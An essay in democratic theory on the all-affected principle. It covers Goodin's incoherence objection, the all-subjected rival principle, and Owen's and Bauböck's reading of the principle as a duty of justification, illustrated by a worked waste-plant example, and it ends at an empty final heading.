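# The all-affected principle as a standard of justification rather than a rule of membership

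## The all-affected principle and the charge that it is incoherent

The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim on how the decision-makers reach it. Most democratic theorists take this to mean a claim to a vote, or at least to some share in deciding. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law in the Justinian Code, *quod omnes tangit debet ab omnibus approbari* ("what touches all must be approved by all"). According to Nederman's *Constitutionalism and Consent* (2024), medieval political and legal writers commonly used the maxim.

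The modern version is usually attributed to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Democracy is rule by the people, but Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely ignored the question of who the people are. Theorists now call the group entitled to take part in a collective decision the *demos*. They call the question of who belongs to it the *boundary problem*, a name that comes from a 1983 article by Frederick Whelan.

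A vote cannot settle the boundary problem. If the inhabitants of a disputed region disagree about who may vote on its future, a referendum on that question needs its own list of voters. A further referendum to draw up that list would need one too, and so on without end. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic, while the citizens of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist would have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have thought either of those boundaries a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, and holding more votes would not have resolved their disagreement.

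Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the problem, because democracy is a method by which a group decides things and so presupposes the group. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had earlier accepted that every people could define itself however it liked. Dahl found that absurd, because it arguably made Britain a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. If we can call that electorate undemocratic, there must be some standard for electorates that does not come from an election. Song (2012) generalizes the point in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*. The circle is vicious only for someone who thinks democracy is pure procedure, and anyone who thinks the procedure serves some value, such as equality, can ask which demos that value calls for.

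The all-affected principle is the most popular answer of this kind, and two examples from Arrhenius show its appeal. In the first, he imagines a United States government that must choose between two sites for an atmospheric nuclear test. Fallout from one site would kill and injure only Americans, and fallout from the other only Mexicans. The government holds a referendum of US citizens, who pick the site that harms Mexicans. Something has gone wrong, apparently because the people with the most to lose had no part in the choice. The second example is a real one, the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which Sweden built on its south coast just across the water from Copenhagen. All of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the reactors, but the Swedish parliament chose the location and the Danes had almost no democratic influence over it.

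According to Fung and Gray (2024) in *The All-Affected Principle*, Dahl thought the principle "very likely the best general principle of inclusion that you are likely to find", but raised doubts about it almost at once. School policy and zoning affect different residents of one city differently, so perhaps each issue needs its own electorate. Heavy taxpayers have more at stake in some decisions, so perhaps they should have more say. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people ought to vote in US elections, and Dahl was not sure the friend was wrong. A determined supporter could accept all of these awkward consequences. Robert Goodin raised a more basic objection in 2007, that on the most natural reading the principle does not pick out any electorate.

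### Goodin's incoherence argument

Goodin, a political philosopher who supports the principle, set out the argument in *Enfranchising All-Affected Interests*. In Song's reconstruction it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the demos for a decision consists of exactly the people whose interests the decision actually affects.
2. Whose interests the decision actually affects depends on what the decision turns out to be.
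3. What the decision turns out to be depends on who makes it.
4. Who makes it is the thing we wanted the principle to tell us.
5. So to know who belongs to the demos we would need to know the outcome, and there is no outcome until some demos has produced one.

The second step is that the set of affected people can change with the option chosen, which can be called *decision-dependence*. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, gives a minimal example with two options, one that changes only A's situation and one that changes only B's. If the first option wins, only A was entitled to vote, and if the second wins, only B was.

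Perfect foresight would not solve the problem in this example. Suppose one option harms only A, the other harms only B, and each person votes in their own interest. If A alone votes, A picks the option that harms B, so the proper demos was B. If B alone votes, B picks the option that harms A, so the proper demos was A. If they vote together, whichever option wins harms only one of them, so the demos was too large. No electorate matches the outcome it would produce. Now suppose each option instead benefits only one of them. A voting alone chooses the benefit to A, which confirms that A was the right demos, but B voting alone would likewise confirm B. The rule therefore gives no answer in the first case and two rival answers in the second.

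Goodin's circle is a different problem from Whelan's regress. Whelan also argued that the all-affected principle leads to a regress: before the affected can vote, someone must decide who they are, and presumably that decision should be democratic too. Arrhenius replies, convincingly, that this begs the question. We can find out who has a relevant interest in a decision by inquiry, much as a utilitarian finds out what makes people well off without putting it to a vote. But inquiry into an outcome's effects doesn't resolve Goodin's circle, because there the outcome itself depends on who is counted as affected.

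The argument depends on what "affected" means in its first step. Arrhenius counts a person as affected when the available options differ in value for that person, whichever option is chosen. David Owen, in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012), also defends a principle of actual effects against Goodin, who resolves the problem differently.

### How the demos comes to include nearly everyone

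The argument above is against a demos made up of the people a decision actually affects. One looser version of the principle would include the people it probably affects, and another would include the people it possibly affects.

Since nobody can wait for the outcome, the principle could include the people a decision will probably affect. This version still seems circular unless the probabilities come from somewhere other than the electorate's behaviour, because how likely an outcome is depends on who votes. In the two-person example, harm to B is close to certain if A holds the only vote and close to impossible if B does.

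Including everyone who is possibly affected does break the circle. If A and B both belong to the demos because each might be affected, membership no longer varies with the result, and most people would say this is the right answer for that case. But leaving an option off the ballot can matter to people as much as voting it down, so Goodin counts every possible outcome of every question that might come up for a vote. Lagerspetz points out that any dollar, or any hour of someone's time, that goes to one purpose could have gone to another, so practically every human being has a potential interest in practically every decision. Goodin accepts this consequence and thinks that ideally almost every person would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

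He grants that this may be wildly impractical and proposes looking for the feasible arrangements that come closest to it. Song reports that he suggests layers of international law above the state and the growth of cosmopolitan democratic institutions.

Goodin thinks such an electorate would not swamp the people who really have something at stake. As Lagerspetz reports the argument, voters with no interest in a question will vote more or less at random, their votes will cancel out, and the people with real interests will settle the result. Lagerspetz considers a thousand affected people and a million unaffected ones, and objects that real voters act on trivial or mistaken interests, on prejudice, and on preferences about how their neighbours should live. The argument is shaky even if the unaffected do vote at random, because a million random votes do not split exactly in half. The typical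 gap is around a thousand votes, as large as the whole affected group. The thousand, voting as a bloc, would still lose about one time in six, and if they divided 600 to 400, their majority would win only a little more than half the time. Including too many people therefore harms those the principle was meant to protect.

Song doubts that weighting votes by stakes, the obvious remedy, would narrow the demos much, because many of a powerful state's decisions affect outsiders' basic interests. For example, some US trade decisions matter more to many Latin Americans than to many US citizens, so a proportional rule would give those Latin Americans more say.

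Lagerspetz raises a more damaging objection. People adopted the all-affected principle in the hope of using it to draw boundaries between electorates. On the "possibly" version there are ideally no boundaries, but a workable system must have some, and the principle gives no guidance on where to put them. Choosing the nearest approximation to a global electorate is of limited help. If the whole of humanity cannot decide a matter, it doesn't follow that the next largest unit should, because whatever made the global vote a bad idea may also count against a national one. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds both the standard and "possible" versions implausible, and would limit the demos to people affected by foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This demos would be smaller than the "possible"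 version's, but for a state with a large army and a large economy it would still include many people.

### The all-subjected principle

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the *all-subjected principle*, which holds that the demos of a government should consist of the people bound by its laws or coercion. A person whom its decisions merely affect has no claim to belong. Song, who calls it the coercion principle, traces it to a concern for autonomy, since coercion makes a person an instrument of someone else's will and so needs a special justification. Lagerspetz connects it with the historical struggle for the vote and quotes the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women have the right to mount the scaffold, they should have the right to enter the legislature. Dahl himself seems to have moved towards a version of it by 1989.

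The all-subjected principle seems able to avoid Goodin's circle. Everyone within a jurisdiction is equally subject to its laws, so one can know before the vote who the subjects are, as Ludvig Beckman has argued. This works as long as the vote does not change the jurisdiction. When a parliament votes on whether to extend its criminal law to foreigners abroad, it is voting on who its subjects will be, so the problem of decision-dependence returns.

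The all-subjected principle does not clearly keep the demos small either. Arrhenius points out that, on a natural reading, a law binds anyone who would be liable to prosecution for breaking it. South African law would then bind people who have never been to South Africa, since they could go there and break it. States also claim the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who counterfeits their currency. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the principle has serious difficulties even on its most credible reading, and that it might do best as part of the all-affected principle, with subjection to law as one way of being affected.

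### Taking part in a decision and being owed an answer

Goodin means his argument to be only about the franchise. In "Proximity Principle, Adieu", a chapter that Fung and Gray (2024) included in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, he writes that the all-affected and all-subjected principles alike "pertain purely to the franchise". The slogan about having a say is looser. Arrhenius allows that a say might be a vote, a veto, a right to make proposals, or only a right to join the discussion. Fung and Gray mention something weaker still, a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect other people's interests. Someone protected by such a duty might never vote, speak, or even hear that a decision was pending.

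By that point the question has shifted from who takes part in deciding to who is owed a justification for the decision, and the all-affected principle can answer either question. On the *membership reading*, being affected entitles a person to belong to the demos. On the *justificatory reading*, it entitles a person to have their interests taken into account and to a decision that can be justified in terms of them, while some other rule, perhaps the all-subjected principle, allocates the votes. In the case of Barsebäck, the membership reading raises the question of whether Danes should have voted on a Swedish power station, and the justificatory reading raises the question of whether the Swedish parliament could have justified its choice of site to someone living in Copenhagen.

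Some theorists recognize the distinction but reject the justificatory reading. Anna Stilz, in *Self determination and the all affected principle*, concedes that one could read the principle as requiring only that affected people have their interests considered, have an advocate, or get a chance to plead their case. She objects that a benevolent monarch could do all of this and still give his subjects no power over his decisions, so she keeps to the narrower reading, on which affected people must share in the power to decide. She is right about the monarch, so anyone who prefers the justificatory reading must give up the claim that it is by itself a principle of democracy, and needs another reason to hold it.

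## The case for reading the principle as a duty of justification

The political philosopher David Owen found such a reason in the arguments for the membership reading. In *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* he examined two arguments for enfranchising the affected, one based on the fact that people's interests are interlinked and the other on the idea that power should track the interests it affects. He concluded that neither argument justifies giving the affected a vote, but that both support a duty on decision-makers to justify their decisions to the people affected. If he is right, the arguments only ever supported this duty of justification, so a supporter of the all-affected principle need not treat it as a fallback for when a global electorate proves impractical.

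The abstract of Owen's article gives his conclusions without the reasoning behind them. His later writing helps to fill in that reasoning, as does *Democratic inclusion* (2018) by Rainer Bauböck, a theorist of citizenship who adopts much of Owen's view.

### Interlinked interests

Defenders of existing electorates tend to cite a shared territory, history or nationality. Goodin thinks what really matters is that people who share these things usually have interlinked interests. Each person's actions keep helping or hurting the others, so it makes sense for them to decide things together. But people's interests are interlinked across borders too. If interlinked interests are what entitle Swedes to decide with other Swedes, a Dane whose interests are just as interlinked with theirs should decide with them too.

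The weak step is the last one, from being affected by a decision to having a right to share in it. If one person's actions heavily affect another's life, the first has good reason to consider the second before acting, and the second can fairly complain if the first doesn't. But this doesn't establish who has the authority to decide. That would require a further premise, that anyone whose interests must count is entitled to share in the decision, and this premise restates the membership reading.

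David Miller, one of the critics who reply to Bauböck in the same book, gives the example of a British Chancellor who raises consumption tax to pay for health care. British tourists then spend less abroad, and the owner of a Mediterranean beach bar loses money. The owner's interests are interlinked with those of British taxpayers, but it would be odd to give him a vote on the British budget. Bauböck thinks Britain owes him an explanation, though providing it would take very little effort. If he rings the British consulate to ask why business is bad, somebody should tell him, but the government needn't write to him.

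In 1974, Robert Nozick used a more famous case to ridicule the all-affected principle. Four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all of their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Owen does not accept that this removes the principle's appeal, and the example does seem to work better against giving the suitors votes than against giving their interests any weight. But it is awkward for the justificatory reading too, because the woman doesn't owe the suitors any demanding justification. "I don't want to" is a complete answer. The duty must therefore fall only on agents who hold public power, or something like it, and cannot say that the matter is their own business. Owen calls his understanding of the principle "constitutional", which suggests that he has public institutions in mind.

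### Power and the interests it touches

The tracking argument starts from the observation that being affected often means being in someone's power. Fung points out in *The Principle of Affected Interests* that even if citizens had perfect control of their own state, corporations, non-governmental organizations and other states would still affect them, and they would have little influence over any of these. Warren adds in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* that people in one country may experience another country's democratic decision as tyranny. Republican theorists such as Philip Pettit would call this domination. A person is dominated, in their sense, when someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, without having to track their interests. If domination is the wrong to be remedied, people should have control over those who hold power over them, wherever that power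 is exercised, and the vote is the most familiar democratic form of control.

Answering the complaint, though, requires powerful people to attend to the interests of those they affect. A vote is only one way to bring this about, and often a poor one. In Arrhenius's nuclear test example, US voters choose the site whose fallout will kill Mexicans. Americans outnumber Mexicans by more than two to one, so if everybody voted for the site that spared their own country, a joint referendum would still send the fallout to Mexico. The decision would be just as bad, even though the Mexicans had been included in the demos.

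Pettit distinguishes two kinds of popular control. People have authorial control over a government when they elect it or settle an issue by plebiscite, and editorial control when they can contest what it does. Bauböck argues that subjection to a government's coercion directly gives people a claim to editorial control, but does not by itself give them a claim to authorial control. If that holds for people a government coerces, it should hold all the more for people it merely affects.

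This reply is less secure than the reply to the argument from interlinked interests. Owen himself uses a standard argument for democracy, that voters neglect the interests of people who cannot vote, however well they mean. In his response to Bauböck, he draws on Dahl's presumption that adults are the best judges of their own interests, and on Thomas Christiano's point that people understand their own interests better than anyone else's, to argue that long-term foreign residents should have the vote in national elections. Why doesn't the same reasoning enfranchise the Danes? Owen would presumably answer that a country's law shapes a resident's job, property and private plans all the time, while most foreign decisions reach an outsider only now and then. That difference is one of degree, large for the owner of the beach bar and much smaller for the people of Tuvalu, whose islands may disappear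 under a rising sea because of what other countries emit. In the ordinary case the tracking argument supports only a duty to justify, but it leaves open whether, in some extreme cases, nobody will listen to the affected until they hold some power.

### What a vote is for

After the Scottish independence referendum, when people were proposing a convention to rewrite the British constitution, Owen (2014) considered what entitles a person to a vote if being affected does not. In *A citizens convention must include a wider range of voices*, he follows Christopher McMahon, who holds that the right to take part in a decision belongs to the people whose actions it guides. Political authority is a right to direct what the members of a group do, and in a democracy the group exercises that right over itself.

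On this view, foreigners living abroad should be able to present their views to the convention, because British decisions will partly shape their lives and there are good moral and epistemic reasons to consult them. But a British constitution would have no authority over them, so they probably should not vote on it. Owen is inclined to treat people not yet born the same way, as the counterpart in time of foreigners in space.

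McMahon's idea explains what entitles someone to share in authority, which neither argument for the membership reading did. Goodin could still reject it. An instruction to drive on the left is a much smaller imposition than a dose of radiation, and someone who cares mainly about what happens to people may not see why the instruction should entitle them to a vote when the radiation doesn't. The disagreement is then about what democracy is for. Bauböck traces the all-affected principle to a view of democracy as a device for satisfying as many preferences as possible and for solving problems of collective action. Someone who holds that view will want to give a vote to everyone with a preference. McMahon's idea fits a different view, on which voters are governing themselves and have no reason to give a vote to someone they do not govern.

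Saunders (2012) argues similarly in *Defining the demos*. He holds that democratic procedures are about the agency of the people, so only agents can have the vote, and he notes that many beings with interests are not agents. He concludes that we should ask about the limits on what a group may do and worry less about who makes the decision. The justificatory reading deals more easily with beings that have interests but not agency. Political decisions affect the interests of newborn babies and many animals, so those who base membership on interests have to explain why these beings cannot vote. A duty to take their interests into account avoids this problem, provided that someone speaks for them.

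Other theorists have made the same distinction. Habermas's discourse principle makes the validity of a norm depend on the approval of everyone affected. Seyla Benhabib argued in 2011 that this is a principle of justification and "not one for delineating the scope of democratic membership", although it can easily look like one. Bauböck quotes her remark in support of his own view. The title of Gillerke's thesis *Voice and Vote* (2022) provides convenient names for the two sides of the distinction. Voice is a claim to be heard and answered, and a vote is a share in the power to decide. Gillerke writes of "two faces" of the all-affected principle, and treats the legitimacy of a right to make decisions separately from the legitimacy of procedures and of outcomes.

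### Bauböck's three principles

Bauböck builds the distinction into a general theory. The all-affected and all-subjected principles, Bauböck thinks, are compatible once we stop asking both of them to say who belongs to the demos, and he adds a third principle that does that job instead:

- If a decision on a democratic legislature's agenda actually affects someone's interests, that person has a claim to have those interests represented while the legislature makes up its mind.
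- Anyone under a government's jurisdiction has a claim to the same protection of rights and freedoms as everybody else there, and a right to contest what the government does.
- Anyone whose own autonomy and well-being depend on a polity's governing itself and flourishing has a claim to be a citizen of it.

Under the first principle, a woman in Copenhagen could claim that the Swedish parliament should hear about the risk to her from the Barsebäck power station, and answer her, before choosing the site. A German student in Malmö, across the water, could make the same claim and could also challenge the plan in the Swedish courts on the same terms as a Swede. A Swede in the far north might be in less danger than either, but would have a vote in the parliamentary election.

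The first claim varies with how much a person has at stake, and Bauböck accepts that outsiders' interests need not receive equal representation. The other two claims do not vary in this way. He gives the example of a law that fixes the school curriculum, which affects children and their parents far more than it affects elderly people without children. In a referendum on the law, all the adults would still have an equal vote, and the children, whom it affects most, would have none. Few people find this scandalous, although it would be if votes had to be allocated according to how much a decision affects each person.

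Defenders of the membership reading can reply that people's interests in having their rights protected and in being citizens somewhere are simply two more interests that a decision can affect. The second and third principles would then be special cases of the first. Bauböck admits that this is coherent, but says that it hides the differences between the claims. That seems right, because a claim to a hearing that grows with the size of the stake differs from a claim to the same legal protection as everyone else, even if both can be described as interests.

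Miller objects that even the first principle offers outsiders too much. He thinks it supports at most a right to a justification after the fact, and only for people who suffer a serious setback that they could not reasonably have avoided by being prudent. Bauböck partly agrees, saying that a justification after the fact is always necessary and often sufficient. A government that imposes trade sanctions on Iran should tell the Iranians why, but it would be absurd to let them help decide on the sanctions. But if outsiders meet Miller's conditions and the harm to them is also unjust, Bauböck insists that legislators should hear from them beforehand, partly because the outsiders know best how the decision will hurt them and how changing it might spare them.

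Owen goes a little further in his response to Bauböck. A right to speak is worth nothing if legislators do not listen, and one cannot assume that they will. He therefore adds a right for affected people to contest a decision on the ground that the process ignored them. They can challenge how the legislators deliberated, but not the result itself.

### Rules for deciding who votes

The duty of justification does not determine who should vote. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (Owen, 2012) proposes an answer in two stages. Before a polity exists, the people entitled to decide whether to constitute one are those whose interests the decision affects. Owen calls them the "pre-political" demos. Once the polity exists, a version of the all-subjected principle applies, and the demos consists of the people under the polity's rule.

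The first stage is surprising because it makes affectedness a membership rule again. Owen had argued that neither interlinked interests nor the tracking of power can justify a right to be included in the demos, so it is unclear what justifies one here. Affectedness may be the only test available before there is a government, since nobody is yet subject to one, but that would not make it a good test. It is also hard to apply at a founding. Bauböck keeps the number of affected people manageable by considering only their interests in the options on an agenda that a legislature has already set. Before a polity exists, there is no legislature to set an agenda, and different proposals (independence, union with a neighbour, partition) would affect different people.

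The simplest alternative is to drop the first stage and use the all-subjected principle throughout. Bauböck's main objection is that this favours whatever borders already exist. Until 1962 Algeria was legally part of France. If subjection to a government gives people a claim to belong to its demos, then France owed the Algerians equal French citizenship. But they wanted a state of their own, and the principle gives no support to that claim. The American occupation of Germany after the Second World War raises a similar problem. Most people think the occupation was legitimate but that annexing the territory would not have been. Yet the Germans were subject to American power, so the principle implies that they should have joined the American demos.

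Bauböck also thinks the rule is circular, since it defines the demos by reference to a government that only a demos can set up. Owen replied to him in private correspondence that a people is entitled to decide on its laws because the laws will bind it, just as a person is entitled to decide what to promise because the promise will bind that person. Bauböck answers that the person exists before making the promise, whereas the rule is supposed to tell us which people make up the "we" that legislates. The analogy fails at this point because Owen's reply explains why an already identified people may bind itself, but the boundary problem is how to identify that people.

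Bauböck's own rule is his third principle, which he calls the *stakeholder* principle. The stake is in being a member of the polity, and a person can have one without caring much about any particular decision. He argues that everybody needs to belong to some political community, because people who belong to none are in an extremely precarious position, and that those who depend on the same community share an interest in how well it governs itself. Newborns qualify because a state is a community that continues across generations. Algerians under French rule qualify for a polity of their own, at least if they have shown a lasting desire to govern themselves and have experienced being denied self-government as oppression. The grandchildren of emigrants generally do not qualify for citizenship of the country their grandparents left.

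The trouble is that citizenship is all or nothing, while people's stakes vary in degree. Peter Spiro, another of the critics in *Democratic inclusion*, argues that people's attachments to states increasingly vary in strength, and that some people who live in a country have little interest in its self-government. A monk may be content as long as the state leaves his monastery alone, and a member of a close diaspora may care far more about the politics of another country. Bauböck replies that even the monk is better off as a citizen of a democracy than as the subject of an autocrat. That may be true, but it does not show how large a stake someone needs to qualify for citizenship. Bauböck's treatment of emigrants also suggests that citizenship and the vote have different thresholds. He thinks the children of emigrants have a large enough stake to be citizens, but that the state may reasonably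 deny them a vote if they have never lived there.

Owen concludes from this that the stakeholder principle determines who the citizens are, but not who votes in ordinary elections. He proposes using it for constitutional decisions, because these change what it means to be a citizen, and the all-subjected principle for choosing a legislature. British citizens abroad would then have had a claim to vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union, however long they had been away, and foreigners who had settled in Britain would vote in its general elections. In 2014 he had wanted resident foreigners to help make the constitution too. By 2018 he reserved that role for citizens and accepted that a claim to belong to a self-governing people rests on having a stake in it. This looks like a retreat from the first stage of his 2012 proposal, since stakeholders now have the role at the founding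 that he had given to everyone affected.

None of these rules has won general agreement. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini 2024) argues that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle fits every case. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), finds both unsatisfactory and thinks the debate has been too narrow. He says we have to settle together who belongs to the deciding body, where and to whom its decisions apply, and which issues it may put on its agenda.

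### The charge of changing the subject

The justificatory reading may disappoint readers who want the all-affected principle to solve the boundary problem. Dahl wanted to know who the people are, but the reading establishes only that the people, whoever they are, owe everybody else an explanation. Stilz objects in *Self determination and the all affected principle* that a benevolent monarch could satisfy such a requirement, and Bauböck comes close to raising the same objection against himself. He imagines an autocratic government that invites representatives of the affected to its deliberations, weighs their interests carefully, protects everyone's rights and submits to independent courts. This government would satisfy his first two principles and still not be a democracy. He finds it degrading because it treats adults like children, for whom other people rightly decide.

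Bauböck and Stilz agree about the monarch but differ over whether the duty of justification has anything to do with democracy. Bauböck looks at how democracies work at home to answer the objection that paying attention to outsiders is only a moral duty, like not poisoning their rivers. We do not usually think that a majority vote in parliament is enough to make a law legitimate. We also expect the government to publish its plans and consult the groups they will hit hardest, and consulting a trade union does not make it an electorate. If laws that affect insiders must meet this condition to be legitimate, he sees no reason for it to lapse when the people affected live across a border. Boudou, in *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle*, likewise defends it as a principle of democratic legitimacy while denying that it should lead to a global demos or to votes for everyone affected. *Deterritorializing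 Democratic Legitimacy*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's 2024 volume, recommends both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles for judging the legitimacy of existing institutions.

The comparison with domestic consultation is persuasive about legitimacy but less so about democracy. Bauböck's autocrat also consults, which may make his decisions more legitimate but doesn't make them more democratic. It seems better to say that the duty applies to anyone who holds public power over others, elected or not, and that a democratic government has it for the same reason a monarch does. Owen's case for the duty is unaffected, because neither of his two arguments requires the decision-maker to be a democracy.

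This reading leaves the boundary problem unsolved, as critics complain, but it makes the problem somewhat easier. Much of the pressure to widen the electorate came from cases like Barsebäck. If the outsiders in such cases have a claim to be heard and answered under any franchise, the franchise no longer has to prevent every harm a state might do abroad, and we can choose it on other grounds, such as who has to live under the laws. Stilz could fairly object that the people of Copenhagen would still depend on the good conduct of politicians they cannot remove.

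## Whether the justificatory reading escapes the incoherence objection

Goodin's objection was that nobody can tell who belongs to the demos until the demos has decided. A little notation shows which versions of the all-affected principle run into this problem. Let f(D) be the option that a group D would choose if it held the votes, and let A(x) be the set of people whom option x affects. The membership reading, in its simplest form, needs a group for which

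D = A(f(D)).

The people who vote must be exactly the people their choice affects. Mathematicians call such a group D a fixed point, because if we let D choose and then look at whom the choice affects, we get D back. There may be no fixed point, or more than one.

On the justificatory reading, we ask of each option x whether the decision-maker, whoever that is, could justify it to the people with a stake in the choice. This test uses neither D nor f, so there is no equation to solve.

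### A waste plant and two valleys

Suppose a region has to put a waste plant in one of two valleys. The north valley has 100 residents, and a plant there would harm each resident's interests by 2 units. The south valley has 80 residents, and a plant there would harm each resident's interests by 5 units. A plant in one valley does no harm in the other, and everybody votes to keep the plant out of their own valley.

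| Who votes | Site they choose | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Northerners | South | Southerners |
| Southerners | North | Northerners |
| Both valleys | South, by 100 votes to 80 | Southerners |

In every row of the table, the voters differ from the people the plant harms. No other electorate, such as a mixed committee or a panel of outsiders, would match them either, because the plant always harms everyone in one valley and nobody else. A matching electorate would have to be exactly the northerners or exactly the southerners, and the table rules out both.

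If we compare the claims instead, the north site is better. The costs total 200 for the north site and 400 for the south, and the largest individual loss is 2 in the north and 5 in the south. The two measures would disagree if the north had more than 200 residents. The result is the same whether a northern council, a southern council or a minister makes the comparison. A joint vote, however, sends the plant south, because a ballot records which site a person prefers and not how much they stand to lose.

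However, people may care who decides. A southerner might mind the plant more if northerners had forced it on her than if she had lost a fair lottery, and then the burden of the south site is not simply 5. We can treat "south site, chosen by northerners" and "south site, chosen by lot" as separate options. This adds comparisons but doesn't reintroduce the equation.

### Owen's defence of "actually affected"

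The justificatory reading looks much better off so far, but the example used a narrow meaning of "affected", on which the plant affects only the people who end up living beside it. Lagerspetz explains that someone might adopt this meaning because, on the usual theories of causation, a non-event causes nothing. If the plant is built in the north, then nothing has happened to anyone in the south.

Owen, in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends a principle of actual effects against Goodin's argument, and then asks how to specify the set of options to which the principle applies. The two tasks are connected because judging whether a choice actually affected someone requires comparing it with the alternatives. If the region builds the plant in the north, a southerner seems to be actually affected because she is better off by 5 than she would have been under the other option,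 and we cannot make that comparison until somebody has said what the options were. Once we know the option set, we can work out who has a stake in it without waiting for the result. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, suggests measuring a person's stake by the largest difference in value for that person between the possible outcomes. By this measure each northerner has a stake of 2 and each southerner a stake of 5, wherever the plant goes.

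Otsuka, in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, offers independent support for the view that such comparisons matter morally. He argues, against consequentialists such as Derek Parfit, that it matters whether a person could have fared better. If he is right, a southerner living beside the plant has a complaint that rests partly on the fact that it could have been put elsewhere.

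This defence also works for the membership reading. If the demos is everyone with a stake in the option set, it includes both valleys in the example whichever option wins, and the circularity disappears. Owen's reasons for refusing the affected a vote therefore have to come from elsewhere, and they come from his criticism of the arguments about interlinked interests and about power. Goodin's incoherence objection defeats the membership reading only when "affected" means "affected by the option that wins", so it is a weaker argument for the justificatory reading than it first appears.

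The membership reading can even lead to the plant being built in the north valley, if votes are weighted. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. If each northerner gets 2 votes and each southerner gets 5, the north site wins by 400 to 200.

This agrees with the comparison of claims because everyone in the example votes according to their real interests. Suppose the company that runs the plant persuades 21 of the 80 southerners that it would be harmless and would bring jobs, and they vote for the south site. The south site then wins by 305 to 295, although the plant would do as much harm there as before. A decision-maker comparing claims would still have to count those 21 people's losses at 5 each. The company might have fooled the decision-maker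 as well, but that would be an error somebody could point out, whereas the weighted vote was correct by its own rules.

### Including people with nothing at stake

Decision-makers will seldom know exactly who has a stake, so it matters what happens if they include too many people. Suppose the region also contains a coastal town of 1,000 people, none of whom the plant will affect. Each of their claims counts as zero in the comparison, so the totals are still 200 and 400, and the largest individual losses are still 2 and 5. The only effect of including the townspeople is the time it takes to establish that they have no stake.

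In an unweighted vote, the townspeople can decide the result even if they vote at random and, as Goodin hoped, their votes largely cancel out. If 1,000 people each toss a coin, one side will typically lead by about 30 votes. The northerners lead the southerners by only 20, so the town would reverse the valleys' own result about one time in four. The reversal would send the plant to the better site, but only by luck.

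Lagerspetz has a deeper objection to Goodin's claim that including too many people does no harm. If people voted only on their interests, those with no interests at stake would not vote, and being absorbed into a larger group would never hurt a small one, so long as its members kept their votes. Every demand for secession, regional autonomy or local government within a democracy would be pointless. Few people believe that, because in practice the larger group will have opinions about how the smaller one should live. Even if it has none now, the smaller group controls its own affairs only as long as that remains true, which Lagerspetz doesn't count as self-rule. He cites Ludvig Beckman's argument that a right to exclude people may matter as much to self-government as a right to include them.

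Weighted votes would solve the problem, since the townspeople would have a weight of zero. Lagerspetz objects that such schemes assume we already know what the issue is, whose interests it affects and how much, and what a fair balance would be, when politics consists largely of arguments about these things. Weighted voting also has a discouraging history. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, a voter once had from 1 to 100 votes, depending on how much tax he paid, and defenders of such systems argued that public decisions affected the rich more. Lagerspetz regards the systems as instruments of class domination but concedes that the reasoning was consistent.

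This objection also applies to the comparison of claims. Somebody has to say that the southerners stand to lose 5 rather than 1, and that person may be biased. But weighting votes requires settling the figures before anyone votes, so a voter whom the officials have underrated goes into the vote with too little power to object. When people argue over whether a decision is justifiable, the figures are part of the argument, and a southerner can challenge hers at any point.

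People with nothing at stake can still do some harm in a comparison of claims, because they may say that they have something at stake. Fung gives the case of a gay couple who would benefit from a law allowing them to marry and a third party whom the idea offends. He suggests that one might treat a lasting partnership as a more fundamental interest than not being offended. In a referendum, the offended person and each member of the couple have one vote each, and nobody has to give a reason. In a comparison of claims, the offended person has to say what he stands to lose, and a decision-maker can reply that it counts for little or nothing. That protects the couple, but it gives the decision-maker a good deal of discretion. Lagerspetz warns that it is hard to define harm in a way that leaves out such meddling preferences without telling people what their own interests are.

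### Finding people before the decision

Bauböck and Owen both want at least some affected people to speak before the decision, so officials must first identify them, and this looks like Goodin's problem again. Nobody would need a list of the affected if the duty of justification required only that a good enough reason exist.

Identifying the people affected is not circular as long as the options have been specified. To find out whom a plant in the south would harm, an official studies the wind, the roads and the river, and the answer does not depend on who will make the decision. The answer may well be wrong, but that is the ordinary uncertainty of any forecast.

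The justificatory reading still involves a milder circularity, because some of the evidence about who is affected comes from the people who get a hearing. If the officials invite people from the two valleys, a southern farmer may mention that the stream by the proposed site runs on into a third valley, to the west, which nobody had thought of. The officials then invite the westerners, who may know of somebody else. Each round depends on who took part in the one before, but the rounds only add people, and since the number of people is finite, the process must stop. By contrast, trying to find a demos by trial and error in the original example would never end. The northerners' choice affects the southerners, so we hand the vote to the southerners, but their choice affects the northerners, so we hand it back.

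In practice the hearings will stop much sooner, when time runs out or when nobody has anything new to report. People who don't know they are affected will report nothing, so the officials may overlook them. A legal duty to notify those whom a decision is likely to affect can reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them. These mistakes are also easier to correct than mistakes about who may vote. If the officials overlooked the westerners, they can still hear them next month, answer them, and perhaps change the design of the plant. Giving the westerners a vote after the count would mean holding the vote again.

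### Who writes the list of options

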